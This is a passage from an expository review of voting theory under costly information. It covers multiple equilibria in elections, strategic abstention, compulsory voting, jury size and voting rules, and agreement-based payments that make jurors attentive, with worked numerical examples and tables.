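In the recent paper *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese finds the same effect in Martinelli's own model of elections. Suppose voters choose between options A and B, A is right with prior probability 3/4, and both errors are equally bad.

If everyone bought a slightly informative signal and followed it, a voter would learn nothing from a tie among the other votes about which option is right. Even after a weak signal for B, she would still think A more likely to be right, so she would do better to vote for A without buying a signal. In equilibrium, therefore, each voter has probability d of doing this. Otherwise, she buys a signal of precision 1/2 + x and follows it.

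The uninformed votes for A widen A's lead when A is right and offset votes for B when B is right, so they make a tie more likely when B is right. Being pivotal is therefore evidence for B, and in equilibrium this evidence almost exactly cancels the prior in favor of A.

These uninformed votes also change how one voter's learning affects another's incentive to learn. Suppose that each of 101 voters votes for A without learning with probability 1/5. If those who learn are right 52% of the time, A can expect 58% of the votes even when B is right. A tie is then unlikely, and the marginal benefit of precision is 0.0085 (with v = 1). If those who learn are right 62.5% of the time, A can expect half the votes when B is right. A tie is more likely, so the marginal benefit more than doubles, to 0.020, and a voter has more reason to learn because the others have learned more.

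Heese shows that learning can be a strategic complement, where one voter's learning encourages others to learn, or a strategic substitute, where it discourages them. If very few people vote for A without learning, others' learning always discourages one's own, as in the usual account of free riding. If more do, others' learning at first discourages one's own and then encourages it. Once B is ahead whenever B is right, further learning by others discourages one's own again because it makes ties rarer.

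Complements make it possible to have two equilibria. Heese gives an example with only 21 voters, the same prior and C(x) = x^2.3. Solving the equilibrium conditions for this case gives:

| | High-information equilibrium | Low-information equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who choose A without learning | 14% | 33% |
| Precision bought by the others | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| A wins when A is right | 92% | 97% |
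| B wins when B is right | 52% | 11% |
| Right decision overall | 82% | 76% |

The low-information equilibrium is hardly better than always choosing A, which would be right 75% of the time. It persists because A's lead makes a tie unlikely, so voters have little reason to learn. Because they learn little, A keeps its lead.

The gap widens as the electorate grows. The uninformed votes cancel the prior only if 4 × n × d × x is close to the logarithm of the prior odds, here ln 3, or about 1.1. This fixes the product of d and x but not which is larger. When B is the right choice, it wins only if d is less than about 2x, so that informed votes outweigh uninformed ones. Heese uses this symmetry between d and x to explain why there should be one equilibrium on each side of that threshold, and gives a separate, rigorous proof.

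That proof covers every cost curve for which Martinelli's electorate would become perfectly accurate, meaning that C′(0) and C″(0) are both zero. One sequence of equilibria becomes perfectly accurate as the electorate grows. In another, voters still buy some information, but the probability that A wins tends to 1 even when B is right. Any sequence in which voters learn and accuracy converges approaches one of these two outcomes. The second outcome still occurs when costs near zero are as low as e^(−1/x), which is flatter there than any power of x.

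### What remains of Martinelli's theorem

Martinelli's main model assumes that voters are exactly indifferent between the options beforehand. Nobody then needs to vote for A to offset a prior, information is always a substitute, and there is only one equilibrium with learning. Heese's result shows that with even a slight lean towards one option, the second equilibrium appears in large electorates.

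Martinelli did consider unbalanced priors, in a theorem that could be read as describing every equilibrium with learning. According to Heese, the theorem shows only that an accurate equilibrium exists. The abstract of Martinelli's published article also refers only to the existence of "a sequence". A large electorate can thus choose well when information is easy to acquire, but is not guaranteed to do so.

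It was already clear that voters could fail together, because in a model without partisans, everyone voting for A and learning nothing is always an equilibrium. That equilibrium is easy to dismiss, since no single vote can change the outcome and a small chance that others will vote differently may be enough to break it. In Heese's bad equilibrium, however, every voter has some chance of being pivotal and responds to that chance correctly.

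*The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information* (Heese 2022) adds that both equilibria still exist when voters are uncertain about each other's preferences, costs and prior beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with Triossi, who also allows costs to differ and claims that, under favourable cost conditions, every equilibrium with learning becomes accurate as the electorate grows. Triossi's argument explicitly excludes equilibria in which one candidate nearly always wins whatever the truth. At least one of these claims probably needs a further condition.

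The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium voters will reach. Heese suggests that it depends on a society's political culture, since people who expect others to follow politics have more reason to do so themselves. On this view, campaigns that only make information easier to get may fail because they don't change those expectations. That would explain why a meta-analysis of coordinated trials found that voter-information campaigns had little effect. But voters may instead have ignored the leaflets or already known what was in them. A better test would change how much people expect others to learn without changing how hard it is to get information. Heese calls for experiments on whether these coordination problems matter in practice.

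## Theory: abstaining when uninformed

In the models where attention takes a fixed amount of effort, whether inattentive jurors abstain or guess is an assumption. When jurors can choose, those who know nothing have a good reason to abstain, even if voting is free.

Suppose one of three jurors has a signal with precision 0.75 and the other two know nothing. If those two abstain, the informed juror decides alone and is right 75% of the time. If they vote by coin toss instead, both vote against her a quarter of the time. Their votes then overturn a right verdict in 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% of trials and a wrong one in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so accuracy falls to 62.5%.

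The first random vote causes the entire loss of accuracy. If only one uninformed juror votes, she disagrees with the informed juror half the time, a coin toss breaks the tie, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. A random vote from the other uninformed juror doesn't lower it further. She could raise accuracy if she knew how the first uninformed juror would vote, because voting the other way would leave the decision to the informed juror.

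### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) shows that even a voter with a strong opinion may prefer to abstain. In its example, voters choose between the status quo and a reform that is better only if it is cheap. Everyone starts out 90% sure that the reform will be expensive. At least one voter knows the truth, but nobody knows how many do.

Suppose all uninformed voters back the status quo, as the prior suggests. One of them can be pivotal only if somebody else has voted for the reform. Only informed voters do that, and only when the reform is cheap, so she should vote for the reform too. But if all uninformed voters back the reform, then by the same argument each of them should vote for the status quo.

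Suppose all the uninformed voters abstain. If one of them voted instead, she could change the result only if there were exactly one informed voter and she voted against that person. She therefore strictly prefers to abstain, even though she is 90% sure that the status quo is better. This is called the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the prize is worth.

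The full model adds partisans, so uninformed voters can now help by cancelling out the larger party's advantage. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's illustration, 36% of the electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28% are partisans of the other, and 36% are independents, of whom one in ten is informed. If the electorate is large, uninformed independents making up 8% of it vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, even if they think that candidate is probably worse. The other uninformed independents, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed 3.6% then decide the election, by a margin of about 5% of the votes cast.

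A large electorate of this kind almost always chooses as it would if everybody were informed. But this depends on informed and uninformed independents wanting the same thing. Kim and Fey (2005) study voters with opposed interests, where facts that lead one group to prefer a candidate lead the other to prefer the rival. They find equilibria in which the result displeases up to two thirds of the electorate.

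### More and less expert voters

Most people know something without being certain. Suppose the best informed of three jurors is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. The other two, who are each right with probability q, can overrule her only if they both disagree with her. When they do, they are more likely to be right than she is only if the square of their individual odds, (q/(1 − q))², is greater than 9. They should therefore vote if q is above 0.75 and abstain if it is below.

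McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, finds a similar rule for large elections in which expertise varies continuously. The better option is usually ahead, so a vote for the worse option is more likely to be pivotal than a vote for the better one, by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of right votes to wrong votes. A citizen should vote only if her odds of being right are higher than this factor.

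If precision is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, those who vote are right 85% of the time on average. They cast 5.8 right votes for every wrong one. The square root of 5.8 is 2.4, and odds of 2.4 to 1 correspond to a precision of 71%. Citizens above that threshold vote, and they make up 59% of the electorate. Some of these voters are less expert than the average citizen, who is right 75% of the time. In another of McMurray's examples, nobody is right more than 51% of the time, and 56% of the electorate still vote.

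Moderately informed people vote even when some other citizens are infallible. McMurray calculates that if a fifth of the electorate were infallible and the rest had evenly spread precision, half of the rest would vote. The correct figure appears to be about 42%, because infallible people make up more than a fifth of those who vote, but the difference does not affect the argument.

McMurray also proves the participation rule that makes the electorate most accurate is an equilibrium. Everyone has the same aim, so nobody can gain by deviating from that rule. Forcing less informed people to vote would reduce accuracy, because votes count equally and these people can shift weight to better informed voters only by abstaining. Discouraging people just above the threshold from voting would also reduce accuracy.

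McMurray notes that this result depends partly on voting and information being free. If jurors have to pay for their own signals, they no longer share quite the same aim, and the equilibrium may not be best for the group.

### Three reasons for a missing vote

A juror may abstain because voting takes time or money. If she is well informed, making it easier to vote or fining her for abstaining adds a useful signal to the jury's decision.

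A juror who abstains to defer to better informed colleagues would do so even if voting took no effort. Fining her for abstaining would only make her cast a vote that she expects to make the verdict worse. A juror who doesn't care about the verdict has no reason to defer, so if she is paid to vote, she may as well guess.

Lastly, a juror may choose not to learn because she can abstain. Her abstention looks the same as the deferential juror's, but she chose to be uninformed and might have read the file if she had known she would have to vote.

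These motives are hard to tell apart in election results. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed constitutional amendment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue that the cost of voting cannot explain the difference, because the abstainers were already at the polls and the amendment came first on the ballot. But some abstainers may have been deferring to others, some may not have read about the amendment because they knew they could skip it, and some may not have cared about it. Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations by deciding who is informed, and *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports behaviour close to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions.

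### What abstention does to free riding

Abstention prevents the harm uninformed votes would do, but it cannot supply signals that nobody acquired. In Bag and colleagues' model, inattentive jurors abstain, and larger juries are still less accurate.

In the earlier example with three jurors and a cost of 0.1, the verdict is right 70.9% of the time. If the jurors were attentive just as often but voted by coin toss when inattentive, it would be right only 65.6% of the time. Abstention therefore adds about five percentage points, but it leaves a larger gap to the 84.4% that full attention would bring. Because every vote cast is informed, the inattention shows only in the low turnout.

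If one juror is already informed, as in the example at the start of this section, the others can eliminate the harm of uninformed voting by abstaining. But when jurors have yet to decide whether to become informed, the option to abstain can make free riding worse, because it makes ignorance less harmful.

### Compulsory voting

When information is free, making people vote can reduce accuracy even if they are all equally competent. Krishna and Morgan (2009), in *Voluntary Voting*, give an example with three voters and two candidates, A and B, who are equally likely to be the better one. If A is better, every voter receives a signal for A. If B is better, each voter receives a signal for B with probability 0.8, say, and otherwise a signal for A. A single B signal therefore proves that B is better.

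If all three voters vote according to their signals, the group is right 94.8% of the time. But a voter with an A signal then decides the outcome only when the other two split, which means one of them has proof of B, so she would do better to vote for B. If everyone must vote and use the same strategy, their best accuracy is 95.0%, with A-signal voters occasionally voting for B. If they may abstain, A-signal voters do so about a quarter of the time, and accuracy rises to 95.6%.

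Krishna and Morgan prove that when voting is voluntary, everyone who votes does so sincerely, so the conflict that Austen-Smith and Banks found between sincere and strategic voting disappears. In one example, signals are right 90% of the time if one candidate is better and 60% of the time if the other is. Allowing abstention in this case raises accuracy by about 3% in committees of 5 to 15 people.

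The argument changes if people want different outcomes and vote for their own interests. Krishna and Morgan describe a model by Börgers in which too many people vote, because each vote makes everyone else's less likely to affect the result, and compulsory voting makes this worse. They add that this conclusion depends on the two sides being evenly matched. If one side is known to be larger, fining people for not voting may be beneficial.

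Compulsion has a further effect if voters have to pay for information, because it can change how much they learn. For three jurors with a precision of 0.75 and no cost of voting, the symmetric equilibria are:

| Cost of a signal | Each attends if she may abstain | Verdict right | Each attends if she must vote | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 70.9% | 89% | 81.3% |
| 0.12 | 34% | 68.1% | 40% | 64.8% |
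| 0.15 | 24% | 64.1% | 0% | 50.0% |

At an information cost of 0.10, compulsory voting makes the jury much more accurate. At 0.12, jurors who must vote still attend a little more often than those who may abstain, but the jury is less accurate because the inattentive ones guess. At 0.15, compulsory voting stops jurors from learning altogether, because a signal adds at most 0.125 to accuracy if the other two jurors guess, compared with 0.25 if they abstain.

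Meyer and Rentschler, in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, find the same reversal in elections where voters want different policies and pay to learn which candidate is closer to their own views. Voting also has a cost in their model. When voting is voluntary, only informed people vote, so anyone who wants to use her information must pay for both the information and the vote. When voting is compulsory, she bears the cost of voting anyway, so learning adds only the price of the information and people are more willing to do it. But compulsion also brings out uninformed voters, which makes each vote less likely to be pivotal and information less valuable. The first effect outweighs the second when information is cheap, but not when it is expensive.

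*Information Acquisition, Strategic Voting, and Improving the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Tyson, 2016) is more favourable to compulsion. In its model, compulsion increases informed voting overall because people want the vote they are forced to cast to benefit them. This seems plausible when learning is easy, but the last row of the table shows that it is not true in general.

### Voters who lean towards one side

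Voters may also differ in how bad they think each kind of mistake would be. Oliveros (2013), in *Abstention, ideology and information acquisition*, lets them differ both in which candidate they lean towards and in how much they care. They can buy a signal of any precision and abstain for free. Apart from partisans, they behave in four ways:

- Strong supporters of a candidate learn nothing and vote for that candidate.
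- People with balanced views who care little about the result learn nothing and abstain.
- Weak supporters buy some information. They vote for their candidate if it is favourable and abstain if it is not.
- Independents, who do not exist in every equilibrium, buy enough information to follow it whichever way it points.

A weak supporter abstains after an unfavourable signal because the signal makes her doubt her candidate but doesn't convince her to vote for the other one. If her candidate is the worse one, a more precise signal is more likely to be unfavourable, so she abstains more often when she is better informed. People who abstain therefore need not know less than people who vote.

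Information is also less valuable to a voter who plans to abstain after one of the two signals, because switching from a vote to an abstention affects the result less often than switching from one candidate to the other. Two voters with almost the same preferences may therefore acquire very different amounts of information if one plans to vote for whichever candidate her signal favors and the other plans to abstain after one of the signals.

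Oliveros also proves that as the electorate grows, the amount that each voter learns tends to zero, and so does the probability that a non-partisan voter abstains. Voters have little reason to defer to people who know hardly anything, so they vote for the side they already favoured. In McMurray's examples, by contrast, more than 40% of a large electorate abstain, because the model takes voters' expertise as given, so it does not shrink as the electorate grows. Deference can therefore protect a large group from uninformed votes only if some members have a reason to be informed other than the hope of changing the result, such as a job that requires them to know the subject.

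## Theory: changing the jury's size and voting rule instead of paying

A court or firm that cannot pay for attention can still choose how many people to appoint, how many votes a verdict needs and whether to consult everyone at once. Payments are worthwhile only if they work better than the best of these arrangements. The simplest choice is size. Koriyama and Szentes define k* as the size of the smallest committee that can reach the highest possible welfare. In their model, the committee always makes the best use of its signals, but a designer can sometimes do better by changing how votes turn into a verdict.

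### Unanimity needs good evidence

A voting rule has to combine jurors' information and also give them a reason to acquire it. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) shows that a rule requiring a large majority to overturn the status quo, with unanimity as the extreme case, can be optimal only if each juror's signal is accurate enough. This holds whatever the signal costs and however the jurors weigh the two kinds of error.

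Suppose all 12 jurors must vote guilty to convict. A juror is then pivotal only if the other 11 vote guilty. If the jury instead has 14 members and 13 guilty votes convict, a juror is pivotal only if exactly 12 of the other 13 vote guilty. This requires one more guilty signal and one innocent signal than before. That pair has probability q(1 − q) whether or not the defendant is guilty, and any of the 13 can be the dissenter, so a juror's gain from learning is multiplied by 13q(1 − q).

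With q = 0.75, the factor is 2.4. The 14 jurors have more reason to learn than the 12, and together they hold more evidence, so unanimity among 12 cannot be the most accurate rule. The factor drops below 1 only when q exceeds about 0.92. For a unanimous jury of n, the factor is (n + 1)q(1 − q). This is never above 1 for three jurors or fewer, so the objection does not apply to unanimous juries that small, even if their evidence is poor.

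The calculation assumes that the designer can find two more jurors and doesn't mind the effort they spend. It also assumes that the jurors are alike, although Persico (2000), in *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, reports that the result still holds when they differ. Zhao (2019), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, however, reports that unanimity can be the best choice if the designer can pick the members as well as the rule, even though it may weaken the incentive to learn.

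### Ignoring evidence on purpose

Under each of Persico's rules, the jury convicts once a fixed number of jurors vote guilty. *Information Acquisition in Committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) allows a much wider range of rules. The designer picks a probability g(k) of convicting when k of the n jurors report a guilty signal. In this model, nobody can check whether a juror has looked at the evidence.

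Everyone agrees that convicting an innocent person costs t and acquitting a guilty one costs 1 − t. The designer ignores the jurors' own costs, which is reasonable if the verdict affects many other people. For each jury size, the designer chooses g(0), ..., g(n) to maximize

Σ C(n, k) · f(k) · g(k), summed over k from 0 to n, where

f(k) = (1 − t) · P(guilty) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k) − t · P(innocent) · (1 − q)^k · q^(n − k).

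Here f(k) is the probability of one particular pattern of reports with k guilty signals, multiplied by the net benefit of convicting after it. If signals were free, the designer would simply convict whenever f(k) was positive. But each juror must also prefer learning to reporting "innocent" without looking,

Σ C(n − 1, k) · f(k + 1) · [g(k + 1) − g(k)] ≥ c,

and to reporting "guilty" without looking,

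Σ C(n − 1, k) · f(k) · [g(k) − g(k + 1)] ≥ c,

where k now counts the guilty reports of the other n − 1 jurors and runs from 0 to n − 1. Everything is linear in g, so this is a linear programme, which a computer solves easily. Gerardi and Yariv prove that the rule that follows the evidence satisfies both constraints exactly when the last signal is worth its price to a single decision maker.

In one of their numerical cases, guilt and innocence are equally likely, q = 0.8, t = 0.7 and c = 0.032. Solving it for small juries gives:

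| Jurors | Rule | Expected loss from errors | Will all of them learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always acquit | 0.150 | |
| 1 | Convict on a guilty report | 0.100 | Yes |
| 2 | Convict if both report guilty | 0.068 | Yes, just |
| 3 | Convict if at least two report guilty | 0.052 | No |
| 3 | As above, but with exactly two guilty reports convict only 72% of the time | 0.059 | Yes, just |

Under ordinary majority rule, a third juror who says "innocent" without learning anything leaves the decision to her two colleagues, and the expected loss is 0.068. Learning would reduce the loss to 0.052, but that gain is only half the cost of learning. Under the distorted rule, if she does the same, two guilty reports from her colleagues lead to a conviction only 72% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.091. Learning would reduce it to 0.059, a gain just large enough to justify the cost.

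The lottery wastes evidence worth 0.007 if all three jurors learn, but it adds 0.023 to the loss if one of them reports "innocent" without looking. Because of this difference, the designer gets a third signal that honest use of the evidence could not have produced, and the jury does better than the best jury of two.

Getting more jurors to learn is not always worthwhile, though. Gerardi and Yariv note that with these numbers some rules would make six or seven jurors learn, while no rule would make five learn. But the best rule for six must waste so much of their evidence that the expected loss is 0.103, slightly higher than with one juror.

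They prove that some distortion is optimal whenever signals take little enough effort to acquire and there are more potential jurors than an undistorted rule can motivate. With very accurate signals, the distortion starts near an even split of the reports, as in the example. With very weak signals, it can look absurd. For example, if acquittal is the default and only unanimous guilty reports justify a conviction, the best way to motivate jurors who would otherwise fall just short of acquiring a signal is to convict occasionally when every juror reports "innocent", because jurors who had learned nothing would all report that.

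A designer who must follow the evidence can even decide worse with more accurate signals. In another of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, ten jurors will each acquire a signal that is 85% accurate, but only four will acquire one that is 95% accurate, and the ten decide very slightly better. More accurate signals cannot hurt a designer who may distort the decision, because the designer can add noise to the accurate reports until they match the weaker ones.

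### Asking one juror at a time

Gerardi and Yariv's jurors all decide at the same time whether to acquire information. *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (Gershkov and Szentes, 2009) proves that, if the designer can consult jurors one at a time, a sequential procedure is optimal for a group with identical preferences. The designer picks a juror at random, asks her to acquire a signal and report it, and then either makes the decision or picks another juror. No juror learns her place in the order or what anyone else has reported.

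The earlier example of three jurors with q = 0.75 and a signal price of 0.1 shows the purpose of this secrecy. Suppose the designer asks two jurors and consults the third only if they disagree. The verdict always matches the one a majority of three would reach, so it is right 84.4% of the time if every juror asked acquires a signal. But the designer needs the third signal in only 37.5% of trials.

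If the jurors knew their places, the third would gladly learn, because she is asked only when her signal settles the matter, and it then adds 0.25. The first two would not, because each of their signals adds only 0.094. A juror who does not know her place has to average over the possibilities. On being asked, she gives herself a 16% chance of being the tie-breaker, so her expected gain is

0.16 × 0.25 + 0.84 × 0.094 = 0.118,

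which is more than the price. Three jurors who could not all be induced to learn when consulted together will therefore all do so when consulted in this way. Their 84.4% compares with 70.9% in the symmetric equilibrium where they may abstain and 81.3% where they must vote. The improvement has limits. A similar procedure with five jurors, stopping once three agree, would motivate them only at prices up to 0.070.

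The procedure also depends on jurors not knowing their place in the order. A juror who receives the file weeks after the hearing can guess that others have disagreed, and one who receives it the next morning can guess that she is first. The procedure could fail completely if jurors talk to one another.

Gershkov and Szentes show that acquiring information and reporting it truthfully is an equilibrium, but there can be others. In the three-juror example, it is also an equilibrium for every juror to say "innocent" without acquiring any information.

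### Letting one vote decide at random

*An Incentive‐Compatible Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Laslier and Weibull, 2013) removes such pooling equilibria when jurors' signals are free. With a small probability, a single vote drawn at random determines the verdict. Otherwise the majority decides. A juror whose vote is drawn decides alone, so in that case she does best to follow her signal, provided it is strong enough to change her mind. If a random draw is likely enough compared with a tie, informative voting is the unique equilibrium.

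The required probability can be small. An earlier version of the article gives an example with three jurors, whose signals are right 80% of the time when the defendant is innocent and 70% when the defendant is guilty. Two jurors think both errors are equally bad, and the third thinks acquitting the guilty is about twice as bad as convicting the innocent. Under majority rule, the third would vote to convict even after an innocent signal. Laslier and Weibull calculate that a lottery probability of about 3.6% is enough to make her vote sincerely. The probability can keep shrinking as the jury grows, so accuracy still approaches 100%.

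The lottery makes informed jurors vote honestly, but it may give jurors too little reason to pay for a signal, a case that Laslier and Weibull leave to future work. A 3.6% lottery gives each of three jurors a 1.2% chance of deciding alone. If q = 0.75, this makes a signal worth an extra 0.3% of the value of a right verdict. At a price of 10% of that value, a juror would need a 40% chance of deciding alone, and no lottery can give that chance to more than two people.

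### Leaving the research to a lobbyist

The designer may also be able to get information from outside the committee. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) studies a committee that must enact or block a policy and a lobbyist who wants it enacted whether it is good or bad. The lobbyist can design any public test of the policy at no cost and must disclose the result. Members can then acquire more information themselves, at a cost, before they vote.

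Akkar proves that it is best to give all the power to the most demanding member, the one who needs the most certainty to enact the policy without further research. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of being good and this member requires an 80% chance. The lobbyist's best test is one that every good policy and a quarter of bad policies pass, since a policy that passes then has exactly an 80% chance of being good. The committee enacts every good policy, blocks three quarters of the bad ones and does no research of its own. If the member in charge required only a 60% chance, two thirds of bad policies would be enacted.

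No other voting mechanism does better on any of these three counts. The members' ability to do their own research still matters, because the lobbyist has to give a dictator who can check easily more certainty before she skips checking.

This result depends heavily on the lobbyist. Without one, a dictatorship is a jury of one, which is right 75% of the time in the running example. The result also depends on free choice of tests. Akkar gives a counterexample with only two available tests, where a demanding dictator enacts 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones, while a more lenient one enacts all the good policies but blocks only a third of the bad ones, so neither is better on both counts. Akkar also assumes that the members reach the equilibrium the lobbyist likes best, and acknowledges that there may be others in which they do research because they expect their colleagues to. The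 theorem seems more relevant to a regulator that relies on an applicant's trials than to a jury of strangers reading a file.

### Whether the designer will keep the promise

Gerardi and Yariv's distorted rule works only if the jurors believe that the designer will apply it. In the three-juror case, two guilty reports out of three mean that the defendant is guilty with a probability of 80%. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 from acquitting and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 from convicting. Once the reports are in, the designer and all three jurors would therefore rather convict, but the rule requires an acquittal 28% of the time. The jurors have already read the file, so breaking the promise does no harm in this trial. But if they expect the designer to break it, they are in effect under ordinary majority rule, and a third juror has no reason to read the file.

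A designer with many cases to decide might keep the promise to protect a reputation, and a computer could run the lottery automatically. Keeping the reports secret spares the designer from having to defend a verdict against the evidence, but it also prevents jurors from checking that the lottery took place. It is also hard to imagine an appeal court upholding a conviction that followed unanimous reports of innocence because it keeps future jurors attentive.

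Some distortions are easier to accept because they look like ordinary rules. Gerardi and Yariv describe a model by Li in which committee members initially favour conviction, and they investigate more when the rule demands stronger evidence to convict than the statistics warrant. A legal standard of proof could openly impose such a rule. Laslier and Weibull's lottery also requires a promise to let one vote overrule the majority on rare occasions. In Akkar's model, the lobbyist must be trusted to publish the result when the policy fails a test.

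Neither choosing the right size and threshold nor the three-juror version of sequential questioning requires such a promise. The verdict always follows the reports, and when the first two agree, a third could not change it. So 84.4% is a fair target for payments in the running example. However, Gershkov and Szentes's procedure only raises the highest price at which all three jurors will learn from 9.4% to 11.8% of what a right verdict is worth to each of them. None of these arrangements gives an outcome-neutral juror any reason to learn.

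## Theory: what a payment for agreement must be to make jurors attentive

An outcome-neutral juror, who cares only about pay and effort, will be attentive only if attentive jurors earn more than inattentive ones. A designer who cannot see who read the file has to base the pay on something else.

### What a flat fee buys

Suppose each juror receives a fee of 0.5 for turning up and voting, and paying attention costs 0.1. An attentive juror keeps 0.4 and a guessing juror keeps 0.5. Raising the fee raises both amounts equally, so a flat fee can persuade people to serve but doesn't give them a reason to pay attention.

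Paying jurors for visible effort can make them attentive, but it doesn't give them a reason to vote truthfully. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, study representatives who vote on proposals for the Cardano blockchain on behalf of holders of its currency. In their model, a representative who works harder attracts more delegated votes, so her voting weight reveals her effort. Sharing a budget in proportion to that weight gives representatives a reason to become informed. But each earns the same whichever way she votes, so she may follow her signal but loses nothing by voting against it.

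If the truth later became known, the designer could pay jurors for being right. With q = 0.75, a bonus of 0.4 gives an attentive juror 0.1 more on average than a juror who guesses, which just covers the effort of paying attention. The designer pays each attentive juror 0.30 on average.

Often the truth emerges too late to base pay on it, or never emerges. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) gives the examples of an expert who predicts the effect of a climate policy and a referee who judges the quality of a paper. A single expert's pay can then depend only on her own report, so she'll give whichever report pays more. *Delegated expertise* (Azrieli, 2022) finds that a designer typically can't make a single expert acquire information under these conditions, but can motivate several experts by making each one's pay depend on all their reports.

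Jurors can be paid for agreeing with their colleagues instead of for being right, because attentive colleagues tend to vote for the right verdict. A juror who wants to vote as they do therefore has a reason to find out which verdict is right. This works only if the colleagues are attentive, because reading the file doesn't help a juror match people who vote without reading it.

### Three jurors and a bonus of 0.8

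Suppose three outcome-neutral jurors have q = 0.75, a cost of 0.1 and an even prior. Two are attentive and follow their signals when they vote. The third receives a bonus if she votes with the majority, that is, if at least one other juror votes as she does.

If she votes for the right verdict, at least one colleague agrees with her 93.75% of the time. If she votes for the wrong one, this falls to 43.75%. An attentive juror therefore earns the bonus with probability

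0.75 × 0.9375 + 0.25 × 0.4375 = 0.8125,

and a juror who tosses a coin earns it with probability

0.5 × 0.9375 + 0.5 × 0.4375 = 0.6875.

Attention raises a juror's chance of earning the bonus by 0.125. To cover a cost of 0.1, the bonus must be at least 0.1/0.125 = 0.8. With this bonus, there is an equilibrium in which all three jurors pay attention and the verdict is right 84.4% of the time. The designer pays each juror 0.8 × 0.8125 = 0.65 on average, for work that costs the juror 0.1.

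Jurors who value a correct verdict at 1 need a much smaller bonus. Each already gains 0.094 from paying attention because her vote may decide the verdict. The bonus has to add only the missing 0.006, so a bonus of 0.05 is enough.

### Which agreement to pay for

The designer could instead pay a juror for matching one randomly chosen colleague, or pay only when all three jurors agree. The table compares these payment conditions for outcome-neutral jurors, and adds two that the designer could use if the truth became known.

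| A juror earns the bonus if | Chance if attentive | Chance if guessing | Bonus needed | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she votes with the majority | 81.25% | 68.75% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| she matches one random colleague | 62.5% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| all three agree | 43.75% | 31.25% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| her own vote is right | 75% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| the jury's verdict is right | 84.4% | 75% | 1.07 | 0.90 |

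The three agreement payments need the same bonus to make a juror attentive because they differ only when her two colleagues disagree, which happens 37.5% of the time. In that case, she always earns the bonus under a majority-contingent reward, half the time under a match with a random colleague, and never under a unanimity condition. Her chance of earning it is the same whether or not she has paid attention, so paying her in this case costs money without making her more attentive.

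In every row, expected pay equals the 0.1 that attention costs plus whatever a guessing juror would earn, so the cheapest condition is the one that pays guessers least. A designer who can also fine jurors can recover this surplus, because the incentive depends only on the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing. For example, a bonus of 0.25 for the majority and a fine of 0.55 for the minority keep the gap at 0.8 but leave an attentive juror with an average of 0.1, exactly the cost of her effort. However, an attentive juror still pays the fine 18.75% of the time.

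The last row has the highest expected pay, even though it uses the truth, because it brings back free riding. A juror who guesses while her colleagues work still collects the bonus three times in four. *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima 2024) studies this case, in which the designer sees only the committee's decision and, later, whether it was right. For any committee size, motivating members then costs the least under majority voting and the most under unanimity. In the three-juror example, requiring three guilty votes to convict raises expected pay from 0.90 to 3.30 per juror. A single juror can then rarely change the outcome when the defendant is innocent, so the bonus for a correct acquittal has to be very large. This voting rule is different from paying jurors only when their votes are unanimous, which is cheap.

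### Larger juries

Unpaid jurors who care about the verdict have less reason to learn as the jury grows. A larger jury has the opposite effect on jurors who don't care about the verdict but receive a bonus for voting with the majority, provided their colleagues are attentive. The majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right, so a smaller bonus is enough to make learning worthwhile.

| Jurors | Bonus for voting with the majority | Expected pay | Bonus for unanimity | Expected pay |
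|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 7.10 | 0.30 |

In both cases, expected pay per juror approaches 0.30, the cost of paying directly for right votes. But eleven attentive jurors agree only 4% of the time, so under the unanimity bonus each works for a small chance of receiving 7.10. The majority-contingent reward is almost as cheap with eleven jurors and pays three times in four.

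Jurors who care about the verdict need a smaller bonus, but the reduction is smaller in a larger jury. If each juror values a correct verdict at 1, the majority bonus can fall from 0.80 to 0.05 with three jurors, but only from 0.44 to 0.38 with eleven.

### The cheapest contract when jurors choose how much to learn

Azrieli proves that paying only for unanimity is cheapest in a more general model. Outcome-neutral experts choose their precision, p = 1/2 + x, at a cost C(x), as Martinelli's voters do. The designer cannot fine them and chooses how much to pay for every possible combination of reports. Whatever precision the designer wants from each expert, one of the cheapest contracts pays only when all the reports match. With an even prior and n experts of equal precision, the expected pay per expert is

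C′(x) × [p^n + (1 − p)^n] / [p^(n − 1) − (1 − p)^(n − 1)].

This depends on the marginal cost C′(x) because a juror who can choose her precision may make only part of the effort. Suppose C(x) = 1.6x², so that a precision of 0.75 still costs 0.1. If the other two jurors have this precision and the unanimity bonus is 0.8, the third chooses a precision of only 0.625. To raise her precision to 0.75, the designer has to double the bonus to 1.6, which means paying 0.70 on average. The figures in the tables above therefore apply to jurors who are either attentive or not, and would be too low for jurors who can be partly attentive.

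The result also assumes that jurors are risk-neutral. If they are risk-averse, Azrieli shows that the cheapest contract for more than two jurors will generally pay a juror in some cases where the others disagree. Roughly, it insures her against the other jurors' bad luck but not her own. This is a reason to prefer a reward that depends on the majority to one that requires unanimity, although the cheapest contract for risk-averse jurors need not take the majority form.

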